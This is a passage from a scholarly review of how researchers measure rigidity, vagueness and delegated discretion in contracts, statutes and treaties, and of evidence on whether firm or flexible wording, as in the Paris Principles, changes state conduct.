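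Beuve, Moszoro and Spiller (2021), in *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability*, found that public contracts were renegotiated more often than comparable private ones, especially where political competition was strong. They attribute this to the public contracts' greater rigidity. If a private school's contract asks for "a suitable lunch", the caterer can change the menu with a phone call. A town hall whose contract lists the menu has to sign an amendment to make the same change, and may insist on one even for something trivial in case a political opponent finds out. A count of amendments is therefore a poor measure of how often the parties changed their arrangement, because it misses informal changes.

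In the doctoral thesis *Does identity matter?*, Jardine (2025) used parking contracts between French towns and one large operator to study whether trust makes contracts less rigid. If it does, a town should want tighter terms with managers it has never worked with. Jardine built a new score and a new dictionary with eleven categories, such as penalties, monitoring and the state of the car park.

The new score was a response to a flaw in dividing by length. Under the 2019 method, a one-page contract with one rigidity word scores the same as a ten-page contract with ten, although the longer one probably constrains the operator much more. Jardine instead scored each word as

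ln(count + 1) × ln(1 / share of contracts that contain the word)

and added up the results. Suppose a quarter of the contracts contain "negligence". A contract that uses it three times gets ln 4 × ln 4, or 1.92, and one that uses it seven times gets 2.88. Repetition therefore adds less and less, and rare words count for more than common ones.

A word that appears in every contract scores zero, since ln 1 is 0. If every town's contract included the word "penalty", for example, the word would add nothing to any contract's rigidity score. The score therefore measures how unusual a contract is within the sample. It will also tend to rise with length, because longer texts have room for more of the listed words.

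Jardine found no significant difference in overall rigidity between contracts with familiar and unfamiliar managers. The categories for penalties, monitoring and the state of the car park did differ clearly in the expected direction. But these effects disappeared when Jardine used the 2019 score, even though the two scores are strongly correlated, and lost significance when Jardine compared contracts only within the same town. These differences are a weak basis for conclusions about trust because they depend so much on the formula.

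### Completeness, length or habit

None of these word counts is a good measure of completeness. Moszoro and colleagues accept that rigidity is different from completeness, though they expect the two to go together. In the sandwich contract, a clause can easily add one without the other. "The school owes nothing on days when snow closes it" fills a gap without using any keywords. "Any dispute about quality shall go to arbitration" contains three keywords but does nothing to specify the quality of the sandwiches.

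The dictionary also misses some rigid clauses and counts words that have little to do with rigidity. An appendix to the American study describes the construction contracts of a public water utility in Oakland, California, which charge builders $1,000 or more for each day of unapproved delay. Such a clause is very rigid, but American drafters call the charge "liquidated damages", a term that is not in the dictionary. The dictionary does include "whereas", which mostly introduces background statements at the start of a contract, as well as "fine", which may describe sand, and "settlement", which may mean payment. The researchers chose the words after consulting legal academics and practitioners and running several trials, but they do not report checking the dictionary against hand-coded contracts.

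Dividing keyword counts by contract length doesn't remove the influence of length. In the American data, keyword frequency fell as contracts got longer in all seven categories. The coefficient for litigation words implies that a contract twice as long has about 46% more of them, but a frequency 27% lower, probably because a contract needs only one section on disputes, however many pages describe the goods. Long contracts therefore look rigid when scored by raw count and flexible when scored by frequency. The researchers reduce this problem by controlling for length in the regression, but it would still affect a ranking of individual contracts by score.

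Drafting habit is harder to rule out. Moszoro and colleagues concede that utility contracts are more likely than others to follow a pattern, with clauses spreading throughout the industry once its leading firms adopt them. They reply that this pattern is what they want to explain, because utilities learned over time which clauses protect them. The Oakland utility fits this account. Its contract templates developed over decades and include many features meant to ensure fairness and limit bid protests, which typically cost the agency $5,000 to $15,000 each.

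The reply is plausible as history, but it changes what the score means for any single contract. If a lawyer copied the arbitration clause from a template, the clause is evidence of what the industry once feared, but only weak evidence of what these two parties wanted. Copying also means that 230 public contracts may contain far fewer than 230 separate decisions. Researchers could check for copying by measuring how much text the contracts share, and then count near-identical clauses only once.

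### When vague wording is efficient

Like treaty negotiators, the parties to a contract may choose vague wording on purpose. Merger agreements are the standard example. Chung notes that they usually include a "material adverse change" clause, which allows a party to withdraw during the months that can pass between signing and completion. The clause is vague even though the companies can afford excellent lawyers.

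The parties could list the events that would justify withdrawal, but any list has gaps. If it names fire, fraud and the loss of a licence, the seller can argue that an epidemic does not count because the parties would have listed it if they had meant to include it. Chung compares this to the reasoning of James Iredell, an American lawyer of the founding period, who opposed a bill of rights because people might assume any unlisted right was unprotected. A numerical test can be manipulated. If the buyer can withdraw when profits fall by 20%, the seller can cut research spending to keep the fall at 19%.

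Parties who write a vague clause choose a standard over a rule and leave the decision to a judge who will know what happened. Robert Scott and George Triantis described this in 2006 as a choice between spending on drafting at the start and spending on litigation at the end. Albert Choi and Triantis applied similar reasoning in 2010 to material adverse change clauses in merger agreements. Most mergers close without a dispute, so the parties usually avoid the cost of litigation. That cost can also be useful, because a buyer who faces a long and uncertain lawsuit is less likely to invoke the clause over a minor setback.

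Economists have found other reasons for leaving contract terms open. Suzuki (2020), in *Efficiently Imprecise Contracts*, models contract language with formal logic and shows that imprecise wording can be efficient when writing is costly. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, in *More is Less*, point out that writing costs don't fully explain this, since parties often leave out events they could easily foresee and describe. They argue that each clause becomes a reference point for later bargaining. If a school's contract with a caterer pays nothing on snow days, the school may demand the same terms when flu keeps half the pupils at home, and the two may find it harder to agree than if the contract had never mentioned snow.

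These arguments show that vagueness can be efficient, but not that any particular vague clause is. Parties also write vaguely because they are in a hurry, copied an old form, or could not agree and hoped the problem would never arise. The wording may be the same in every case. One party may also exploit the vagueness, a risk that is easy to miss in the merger example. Among Reynolds's contractors, those with long records of disputes got tighter price terms, presumably because the Air Force did not want to argue with them later.

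Leaving the decision to a judge also works only if the parties can go to court, as they can over a merger. A coder who records that a clause is vague should therefore record who, if anyone, can interpret it.

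## Coding discretion: who decides what a clause requires

A vague clause restrains a party very little if that party decides what it means, but it can restrain the same party a great deal if a court decides. Suppose a river treaty lets a state close a shared dam when this is necessary for public safety. Small changes in the wording give the decision to different people:

| Wording | Who decides whether closure is necessary |
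|---|---|
| A state may close the dam if this is necessary. | A tribunal if one has jurisdiction, otherwise each state for itself |
| A state may close the dam if it considers this necessary. | The state that wants to close it |
| A state may close the dam if the River Commission considers this necessary. | The Commission |

All three are discretionary clauses, which let someone decide whether, when or how to act. They all contain the word "necessary", so DIMI, the count of vague words in treaties, would score them the same.

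### Self-judging clauses

The second wording is self-judging, because the party invoking the clause decides whether its condition is met. The best-known example is the withdrawal clause in many arms control treaties. Under Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and describe the events.

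The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In December 2001 it gave six months' notice, citing the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Russia called the decision a mistake, but the treaty gave no court the power to review it.

A self-judging clause can still contain exact duties. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, and other states have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid. Much of the legal argument is about the notice period, which is the precise part of the clause.

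Courts pay close attention to who decides what a clause requires. A 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that it could review whether American measures met that test. It contrasted the treaty with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which allows a state to take security measures "which it considers necessary".

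Even the GATT wording doesn't rule out all review. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could check whether a war or similar emergency existed, but left most of the judgment about necessity to the state. A coder should therefore record both who makes the first decision and who, if anyone, can review it.

### Delegation to courts and agencies

A treaty that gives the decision to someone other than the bound state may involve delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) uses the term for cases in which at least two states authorise an international body to decide something or to act. A self-judging clause delegates nothing in this sense, because each state keeps the decision. An ordinary promise delegates nothing either. For example, the first 71 articles of the migrant workers' convention set out what states must do, and only later articles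 establish a committee with authority of its own.

Bradley and Kelley note that precision, which indicates a high level of legalization, may indicate a low level of delegation. If the river treaty bans discharges of more than five kilograms of mercury a year, the Commission only has to measure the mercury. If the treaty bans "harmful" discharges, the Commission also decides what counts as harmful. Its formal powers are the same in both cases, so it would get the same score on the delegation scale of 2000, even though the vaguer treaty lets it decide much more.

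The body's independence also matters. Bradley and Kelley count a council of member states as an international body and treat its independence as variable. If the River Commission consists of government delegates who must all agree, each state can block a ruling that a discharge is harmful, so vague wording gives the Commission little power over any of them.

The decision-maker can also change while the text stays the same. From 1984 to 2024, US federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to reach their own reading. It added that Congress can still give an agency flexibility with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Cass similarly argues in *Fixing Deference* that the deference courts owe an agency depends partly on the scope and type of discretion the law grants. A coder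 who recorded an ambiguous clause as giving an agency discretion in 2023 might have to recode it in 2025.

### The discretion index

Political scientists who study legislatures have a standard way to measure how much discretion a statute leaves to the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, use the example of benzene, a toxic chemical. If Congress had written a limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to apply it, because the courts would have overturned any other limit.

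Congress instead asked for standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The Secretary chose a limit of one part per million in 1978. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1980 because the agency had not first found a significant risk at the old limit. Under this vague wording, the agency made the initial decision about what the statute required, subject to a final decision by the court.

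Epstein and O'Halloran's index starts with the share of a law's provisions that delegate discretionary authority to the executive, *r*. It then subtracts a term for the constraints on that authority, *c*:

*r* = delegating provisions / all provisions

*c* = (types of constraint in the law / 14) × *r*

*d* = *r* − *c*

The fourteen types of constraint include time limits, spending limits, public hearings, reporting duties, appeals and approval by Congress. Suppose 10 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, and the law contains seven of the fourteen types. Then *r* is 10/40, or 0.25, *c* is 7/14 × 0.25, or 0.125, and the discretion score *d* is *r* − *c*, or 0.125. A law in which every provision delegates without constraint scores 1.

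Epstein and O'Halloran applied the index to 257 important US laws passed since 1947, coding the summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*. On average, 28% of a law's provisions delegated authority (*r*), and the discretion score was 18%. They also report an average "constraint ratio" of 31%. This cannot be *c*, which is never larger than *r*, and subtracting it from 28% would give negative discretion. The figure fits the share of the fourteen types of constraint found in a law, before multiplication by *r*. The reported frequencies of the types add up to about 4.4 per law, and 4.4/14 is 31%.

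Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and many of them dealt with taxes, social security or the minimum wage. Only three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority. Laws on defence, health and the environment were often among those that delegated the most. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, which supports the idea that legislators delegate less to an executive they distrust. Over the whole period, the delegation share stayed fairly constant while constraints increased.

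The index is easy to calculate, but its weights are hard to defend. An agency whose decisions take effect only when Congress approves them has very little discretion, yet this constraint lowers the score by only one fourteenth, the same as a duty to file reports. A constraint on one minor power also reduces the score for every power in the law. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (2023) warns against assuming that this kind of constraint ratio is valid, and notes that some researchers have begun to separate out constraints that affect the whole delegation.

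The index also does not measure how wide each power is. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a law that limits an agency to setting farm price supports between 60% and 90% of a benchmark called parity. None of the fourteen types clearly covers a range like this. A law that let the agency choose any "appropriate" level could get the same score, although it would give the agency far more freedom.

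### Parsing union contracts

Coding statutes by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs that use grammar to find duties and powers. *The Language of Contract* (Ash, MacLeod and Naidu, 2019) applied this method to 29,841 English-language union contracts from Canada, which contain 10.8 million sentences. One program replaced pronouns with the nouns they stand for. Then a dependency parser, which works out the grammatical relations between words, identified the subject and verb of each sentence.

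Take the sentence "The employer shall grant the employee two days of leave." The parser identifies "employer" as the subject, "shall" as the modal verb and "grant" as an active verb. It finds no negation. The researchers' rules then classify "shall" as strict and assign the sentence to the category of obligations, with the employer as the party that owes the duty. Other versions of the sentence go into other categories:

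| Sentence | What the rules use | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The employer shall grant leave. | Strict modal, active verb | Employer's obligation |
| The employer may grant leave. | Permissive modal, active verb | Employer's permission |
| The employer shall not refuse leave. | Negated modal, active verb | Employer's prohibition |
| The employee shall be granted leave. | Strict modal, passive verb | Employee's entitlement |
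| The employee shall be required to take leave. | Strict modal, verb of obligation | Employee's obligation |
| The employee shall be laid off. | Strict modal, passive verb | Employee's entitlement |

The last code is plainly wrong, and "employee shall be laid off" is among the most frequent combinations in the contracts. The rules handle "shall be required" correctly only because "require" is on a special list of verbs. Read in full, a layoff clause might also favor some workers. "Employees shall be laid off in reverse order of seniority" protects senior employees by having junior ones laid off first, so a single code for "the worker" cannot describe it.

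The choice of active or passive voice also affects who appears to have rights. "The employer shall pay overtime" counts as an obligation on the employer, while "The employee shall be paid overtime" counts as an entitlement of the employee, though both require the same payment. Ash and colleagues found about as many obligations on employers as on employees, but nearly all entitlements went to workers. Part of that pattern may come from how lawyers phrase the same duty. Their main measure, the share of clauses that favour workers, largely avoids the problem because it includes both workers' entitlements and employers' obligations.

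The average contract had 428 obligations, 241 entitlements, 23 prohibitions and only 4 permissions. The permissions count looks too low. "May" accounts for about 12% of the modal verbs in the researchers' tabulation, and the average contract contains 332 modal verbs, which implies about 40 uses of "may" per contract. Some of these would be negated or passive, but probably not the nine in ten needed to explain a count of 4. Researchers using these counts to study discretion should check the permissions category first.

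The permissions in a contract also don't show all of an employer's discretion, because managers usually keep any power the contract doesn't restrict. An employer can often reorganise a shift, for example, without a clause allowing it. Ash and colleagues found that longer contracts gave workers more control, which they take as a sign that firms have authority by default.

They also found that worker entitlements increased when income taxes rose, which is consistent with unions replacing taxed wages with untaxed benefits. *Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, reports the same pattern for worker rights and estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in these rights is worth about 5.7% of wages. In a check against a lawyer's annotations, 91% to 99% of the clauses the program put in a category belonged there, but the check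 did not measure how many clauses the program missed.

### Parsing state laws

Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, applied nearly the same rules to the laws that the 50 US states passed in the twentieth century. When states adopted merit systems, which stop politicians from hiring and firing civil servants at will, the number of legal provisions rose by about 15% (95% interval roughly 1% to 30%). Vannoni and colleagues concluded that legislators wrote more detailed laws to control officials they could no longer dismiss.

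The increase followed the reforms, which supports that explanation. But a count of provisions is a weak measure of discretion because it includes permissions as well as prohibitions, and both increased. A new clause under which an official "may" act would therefore count as a reduction in discretion.

The second question was whether legislatures delegate more to a governor of their own party. Vannoni and colleagues found that they do, in line with Epstein and O'Halloran's result for Congress. They adapted the discretion index as

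delegation = *D*/*M* − (*C*/*M*) × (*D*/*M*)

where *D* is the number of statements delegating to the governor, *C* the number constraining the governor, and *M* the number of all statements in that session's laws. They could not draw up a fixed list of possible constraints for 50 states and a century of laws, so they divided by *M* instead.

That change means the constraints barely affect the score. Suppose a state's laws contain 10,000 statements, of which 100 delegate to the governor and 50 constrain the governor. The delegation share is 1%, and the constraints lower it only to 0.995%. In Epstein and O'Halloran's version, a law with half of the possible types of constraint would lose half its score. Vannoni and colleagues report that their finding also holds for the delegation share alone. This is reassuring about the finding, but it is also what one would expect if the constraints change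 the score so little.

A more basic problem is that the program identifies delegation by a strict modal and an active verb, as in "The governor shall appoint a commissioner by 1 March." It classifies "The governor may appoint as many inspectors as necessary" as a permission, which the formula leaves out, although this sentence gives the governor far more discretion. The measure is therefore closer to a count of tasks assigned to the governor than of decisions left to the governor.

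Vannoni and colleagues tested the rules against political scientist Fabio Franchino's hand coding of more than 150 European laws. The program's counts explained 44% of the variation in Franchino's counts of delegations, but only 6% of the variation in his counts of constraints. In a separate blind check on state laws, the program's coding matched that of human coders more than 80% of the time and had fewer errors than a simple count of modal verbs. The evidence that the rules work is therefore reasonable for delegations but very weak for constraints.

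### Training a classifier on European laws

Another approach is to train a program on examples. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained a classifier on Franchino's hand-coded data and applied it to all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. Training it on a random 10% of the hand-coded provisions was enough to reproduce an important finding from the original research.

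The *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* describe how researchers split 158 laws into 8,417 provisions and recorded which words and two-word phrases each one contained. The researchers then fitted a series of decision trees, which check features such as whether a provision contains "member state". The classifier combines the trees' results into a probability and marks a provision as delegating if the probability exceeds 50%.

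Only 6.3% of the provisions delegated power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so a classifier that never found any delegation would be right almost 94% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on the F1 score, which combines the share of marked provisions that do delegate with the share of delegating provisions that the classifier finds. If a classifier marks 100 provisions, 75 of them correctly, and misses another 25, its F1 is 0.75. The researchers' classifier scored 0.754 for delegation to the Commission and 0.730 for delegation to member states. These scores are good enough for studying trends across thousands of laws, but a lawyer could not rely on the classifier for a particular clause.

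Constraints were again harder to classify, mainly because there were few examples. The training data had 35 provisions giving people a right of appeal against member states' decisions, but only one requiring member states to hold public hearings. The researchers trained classifiers for eight of the twelve types of constraint on member states but still divided by twelve, so a law that contained all twelve could score no more than 0.67 for constraint.

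*Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simpler task, finding sentences that impose a legal duty on a specific person or body. A grammar-based program was right 80% of the time, and a language model trained on legal text 84%. Krippendorff's alpha between the two was only 0.58, so they often made different mistakes. Researchers could have a human coder check the sentences on which the programs disagree, which would use the coder's time much better than checking sentences at random.

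### Passive verbs, cross-references and distant exceptions

Brandsma and colleagues point out that EU laws often contain sentences such as "It shall apply from 23 November 2016", in which "shall" imposes no duty. They count a sentence as regulatory only if it names who must act. This rule excludes those sentences, but it also excludes some that do impose a duty, such as "The report shall be submitted by 1 March", where the person who must submit the report may be named only in the previous paragraph.

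Cross-references cause a similar problem. Article 286 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea provides that, "subject to section 3", any unsettled dispute shall "be submitted" to a court or tribunal at the request of a party. The grammatical subject is the dispute and the verb is passive, so rules like those for the union contracts would code no duty for states or power for courts, even though the article is one of the most important delegations in the treaty.

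A program that recognised the delegation could still overstate it, because section 3 excludes some disputes and lets states opt out of others, as China did in 2006 for disputes over maritime boundaries and military activities. To find out whether a court can decide a particular dispute, a coder has to read Article 286, section 3 and each state's declarations, which are not in the treaty.

Exceptions can also be far from the duty they limit, with no cross-reference. Article XI of the GATT bans most import quotas. The exceptions for measures such as those protecting health are in Article XX, and the self-judging exception for security is in Article XXI. Coding Article XI alone makes the ban look much firmer than it is. Averaging the codes for all three articles is not much better, because the security exception would count as one clause among many even though it applies to every duty in the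 agreement.

If negotiators changed "which it considers necessary" in Article XXI to "which is necessary", a tribunal could review a government's security claims much more closely. The sentence would still contain "shall" and "necessary", so its modal-verb code and DIMI score would stay the same.

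## Whether wording changes conduct

Rewording the GATT's security exception could give tribunals more to review, but governments might impose the same trade restrictions under either version. Scholars disagree about how much wording affects conduct, and even in which direction.

### Rival predictions

In the early 1990s the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They traced most noncompliance to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. When a clause is vague, a government can sincerely believe it is complying while other parties to the treaty think it is not. More exact wording should therefore improve compliance even if nobody punishes violations.

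Ambiguity cannot explain every failure to comply. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set national ceilings for several air pollutants, and some parties exceeded theirs even though the parties have not disagreed about what the text requires.

Goldstein and Martin argue that precise trade rules help threatened industries organise against an agreement. Their argument and Chayes and Chayes's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Goldstein and Martin mostly ask whether governments can reach an agreement and keep political support for it, while Chayes and Chayes ask how states behave once they have one. If opponents block the most painful precise agreements, the precise agreements that survive will tend to be easy to obey, and comparing them with vaguer ones will exaggerate precision's effect on compliance.

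### The selection problem

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised a broader version of this objection. They accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but argued that most treaties require only modest changes.

They compare the problem to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both groups of orchestras make few mistakes, and about the same number, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and she cannot interpret the number of mistakes without knowing how hard the music was.

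Downs and colleagues measure how deep a treaty is by comparing the conduct it demands with how states would have behaved if there had been no treaty. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from what states were doing when they signed or from the earlier trend. In their model of two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A record of good compliance with little enforcement may therefore mean only that states have avoided deep agreements.

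Their argument is about the substance of treaties, but it also applies to wording if negotiators save firm language for promises that are easy to keep. Suppose a treaty has ten easy provisions, which states carry out 90% of the time however they are worded, and ten hard ones, which states carry out 30% of the time. The negotiators use firm language for eight of the easy provisions and two of the hard ones, and flexible language for the rest. States will then carry out 78% of the firm provisions and 42% of the flexible ones, even though the wording has no effect.

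A researcher could solve this problem by assigning wording to provisions at random, but governments do not draft treaties that way. The same problem affects the finding that French public authorities renegotiate their more rigid parking contracts more often, since the authorities chose the rigid terms. The next best evidence comes from a text whose drafters had little chance to match the wording to the difficulty of the task.

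### Firm and flexible language

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied such a text. They call a provision flexible if it is vague, optional or subject to a caveat, and firm if it is none of these. A duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical is firm. Negotiators can make it flexible in three ways:

| Technique | Wording | What a state that destroys 500 tons can argue |
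|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Destroy "substantial quantities" | 500 tons is substantial |
| Option | "Make efforts to" destroy 1,000 tons | It tried |
| Caveat | Destroy 1,000 tons unless national security requires otherwise | It needed the rest |

The definition leaves out reservations, withdrawal and opt-out clauses because a state has to invoke those openly at a particular time, whereas flexible wording is available to every state all the time.

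Flexible language therefore covers more than imprecision. Only the first technique in the table makes the required conduct less exact. The second weakens the obligation, and the third can give the state discretion. Under some schemes for coding obligation, a duty to make efforts would count as binding, but Linos and Pegram treat it as optional.

One possibility is that wording doesn't matter, because states ignore agreements they dislike. Another is that it matters by degrees, so that firm provisions change conduct a lot, flexible ones a little and omitted ones not at all. Many negotiators assume the second when they accept a weak clause as better than nothing.

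Linos and Pegram introduced a third possibility, that flexible wording can backfire. A government that wants credit for joining an agreement but finds compliance burdensome may focus on the firm provisions, where critics can easily spot a failure, and do less on the flexible ones. Linos and Pegram expected this most from authoritarian governments setting up human rights monitors, since such governments want to look respectable but have more to fear from a powerful monitor.

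### Three days in Paris

The Paris Principles describe how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent public body that promotes and protects human rights. The United Nations convened a workshop on these institutions in October 1991, mainly to encourage cooperation among them. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, most of them from national institutions, NGOs and international bodies. Many governments stayed away because they expected the workshop to achieve little.

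The participants spent most of the first two days describing their own institutions, while four of them, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately drafted a set of principles. The full meeting adopted the draft on the last day without debate. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in a non-binding resolution, without a vote. Observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

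Governments had almost no opportunity to soften the provisions they expected to find difficult. The drafters also made mistakes, partly because they knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against the state. One person close to the talks recalled that "we didn't have Google" and that participants did not know the Spanish version of the office existed.

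Linos and Pegram identified 22 safeguards that can make an institution more independent or effective. Law students then coded which of these each of 107 countries had included when it founded its institution. To check whether the drafters had reserved firm wording for easy or unimportant safeguards, Linos and Pegram compared the three groups:

| | Firm | Flexible | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safeguards | 8 | 9 | 5 |
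| Examples | Founding by constitution or statute; advice on legislation | Hearing individual complaints; power to compel evidence | Immunity for officials; dismissal only for cause |
| Average share of earlier institutions with the safeguard | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Share of safeguards in a 1978 UN draft | 75% | 56% | 80% |
| Importance, rated by experts out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Difficulty, rated by experts out of 5 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.22 |

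The firm safeguards were no easier to adopt than the flexible ones and, judging by the minutes, were about as controversial in Paris. The experts rated them slightly more important, which suggests that negotiators did not save firm wording for trivial matters. But the 36 experts gave these ratings more than twenty years after the meeting, and the Principles may have shaped their views.

With only 22 safeguards, these comparisons can rule out only large differences. In the row on the 1978 draft, for example, gaps of 19 and 24 percentage points are not statistically significant. The drafting history is better evidence against selection than the table is.

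### What governments adopted

The main analysis covers institutions that countries founded after the Paris meeting. It tests whether a given country was more likely to adopt the safeguards that the Principles recommend firmly than the other safeguards. Because the analysis compares safeguards within each country, a country's wealth or general attitude to human rights cannot explain the difference.

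The estimated probability of adoption was 74% for a firm safeguard and 55% for an omitted one. Flexible safeguards were no more likely to be adopted than omitted ones. The gap between firm and omitted safeguards was much wider in authoritarian states (81% against 42%) than in democracies (73% against 60%).

Linos and Pegram also compared institutions from before and after the meeting. These are the estimated probabilities that an institution had a safeguard of each kind:

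| | Firm, before | Firm, after | Flexible, before | Flexible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 64% to 44% in authoritarian states is the main evidence that flexible wording can backfire. But safeguards that the Principles omitted also became rarer in those states, and the estimates cannot show whether the two declines differ. Authoritarian governments may have cut back on every safeguard that the Principles did not firmly recommend, in which case flexible wording did no more harm than leaving the safeguard out.

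The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than the main analysis because it compares different countries. Countries that acted early and those that acted late had similar levels of wealth, democracy and respect for human rights, but the comparison includes only 30 authoritarian states, and the early and late groups may have differed in other ways. Linos and Pegram call these results tentative.

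Politicians can use a weak clause to defend leaving something out, as happened in Chile. When Chile founded its institution in 2009, it included several firmly recommended features that had been rare in Latin America, such as representatives of civil society. It left out the power to hear individual complaints, which an institution "may" have under the Principles. The minister Antonio Viera-Gallo told legislators that, according to the Principles, this power was not indispensable. A UN representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it.

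Viera-Gallo also argued that Chile's prosecutors already had a near monopoly over such matters. Conservatives had long worried that a new body would reopen the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship. The government might have refused the power even if the Principles had said "shall", but the wording made the refusal easier to defend because Chile could still claim to follow the Principles strictly.

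### What else could explain the result

The drafters knew commissions, which have several members and often advise on legislation, much better than they knew ombudsmen. They were therefore more likely to omit features common among ombudsmen but rare in commissions, or to word them flexibly. If commissions became more popular in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to the wording, firmly worded safeguards would have spread and flexibly worded ones would not, even if the wording itself had no effect.

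Linos and Pegram reply that the commission model spread because of the Principles themselves. That is plausible, especially in Chile, where the ombudsman was the obvious regional model. But governments may have copied the commission as a package without weighing each "shall" and "may". In that case, the study would show that a UN template influenced them, but it would provide much less evidence about the effect of wording in individual provisions.

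The small number of safeguards also limits the precision of the estimates. The analysis covers as many as 71 countries, but the wording of each safeguard was the same for every country, so there are only 22 cases of a safeguard being worded firmly, worded flexibly or left out. The reported standard errors account for similarities within each country but not for this repetition, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. However, nearly every firm safeguard that was not already widespread became more common, so the result does not come from one or two unusual safeguards.

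It is also hard to say which property of the wording mattered. The coding was reliable, with a second scholar putting 21 of the 22 safeguards in the same category (alpha = 0.93), but this was easy largely because the Principles use "shall" for most firm recommendations and "may" for most flexible ones. According to a 2016 article by Linos and Pegram for Good Authority, a political science website, one firm recommendation is that an institution "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible. This wording is strong but hardly precise, so the study is better evidence about the strength of provisions than about their precision.

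Firm wording may also have worked because someone was checking compliance. A network of national institutions gave "A" grades to members that had all the firmly recommended features. A good grade brought status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, but apparently no aid or loans. Linos and Pegram suspect that the grades helped these features spread, partly because campaigners could point to a poor grade. If so, the same wording might have had much less effect without grading.

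The outcome measured here is an institution's design on paper. A government can give a commission the power to investigate and then deny it the money to do so. Experts rated institutions with more safeguards as more effective, including in authoritarian states, but this is only a correlation.

Linos and Pegram consider the Principles a hard test, because the text is not binding and states cannot enforce human rights by retaliating in kind. But the test was easy in another respect, because closing coal plants or disarming is far harder than copying a clause into a statute. In 2016, Linos and Pegram warned that governments might concentrate on the firm provisions of the Paris climate agreement and neglect the flexible ones on adapting to climate change. The human rights data make this a reasonable worry but cannot show that governments did so.

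Firm wording can also deter countries from founding an institution. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have founded one sooner if the strong recommendations had been more flexible. The main estimates cannot include this effect because they cover only countries that founded an institution.

### A survey experiment on torture

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who reads what. In 2013 the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace published a survey experiment on Americans' support for torturing captured combatants who might know about future attacks. Randomly chosen respondents were told that international law prohibited the methods in question, and they were about 6% less supportive than those who were not told.

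Wallace also varied obligation, precision and delegation separately. The level of obligation seemed to make little difference, while the precision of the rules and how far states had delegated enforcement to third parties mattered much more. Law had the strongest effect where the pressure to use torture was greatest.

The weak result for obligation does not contradict the Paris findings. Wallace varied how binding the law was, whereas the Paris text was entirely non-binding and its provisions differed only in strength. Respondents may also have had little reason to care about legal status, since few members of the public would think about the legal consequences of a breach while answering a survey.

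The experiment measures opinion, which a government need not follow. Officials can conceal torture, call it something else or decide that voters care more about other things. The respondents were also all American, and people in countries with more experience of international courts might react differently to delegation.

### The protocol to the women's rights convention

In *International Human Rights Law and Women's Access to Abortion*, Gaudio and Welch (2025) examined national abortion policy. Nearly every state has joined the UN convention on women's rights, but many have not ratified its optional protocol, which lets the convention's expert committee hear complaints from individuals and investigate serious abuses. Gaudio and Welch expected the protocol to lead to more liberal abortion laws where women's groups were strong enough to use it.

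They scored each country's abortion law on six grounds, such as rape and danger to the woman's life. A ground counted +1 if the law allowed abortion, −1 if it prohibited it and 0 if the sources did not mention it, so scores ran from −6 to +6. Women's participation in civil society ran from 0 to 1. They then used five matching methods to make countries that had and had not ratified as similar as possible on measures such as wealth, religion and democracy. In the best-matched data, which cover 1997 to 2015, the estimated effect of ratification was

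effect = −2.47 + 3.98 × *W*

where *W* is women's participation. At 0.5 the estimate is slightly negative, at −0.48. At 0.9 it is +1.11, roughly what a country would gain if its law began to allow abortion on one more ground. The effect was clearly above zero only when participation exceeded about 0.7, which was true of 39% of the observations. The other four methods also found that ratification was associated with more liberal laws as participation rose.

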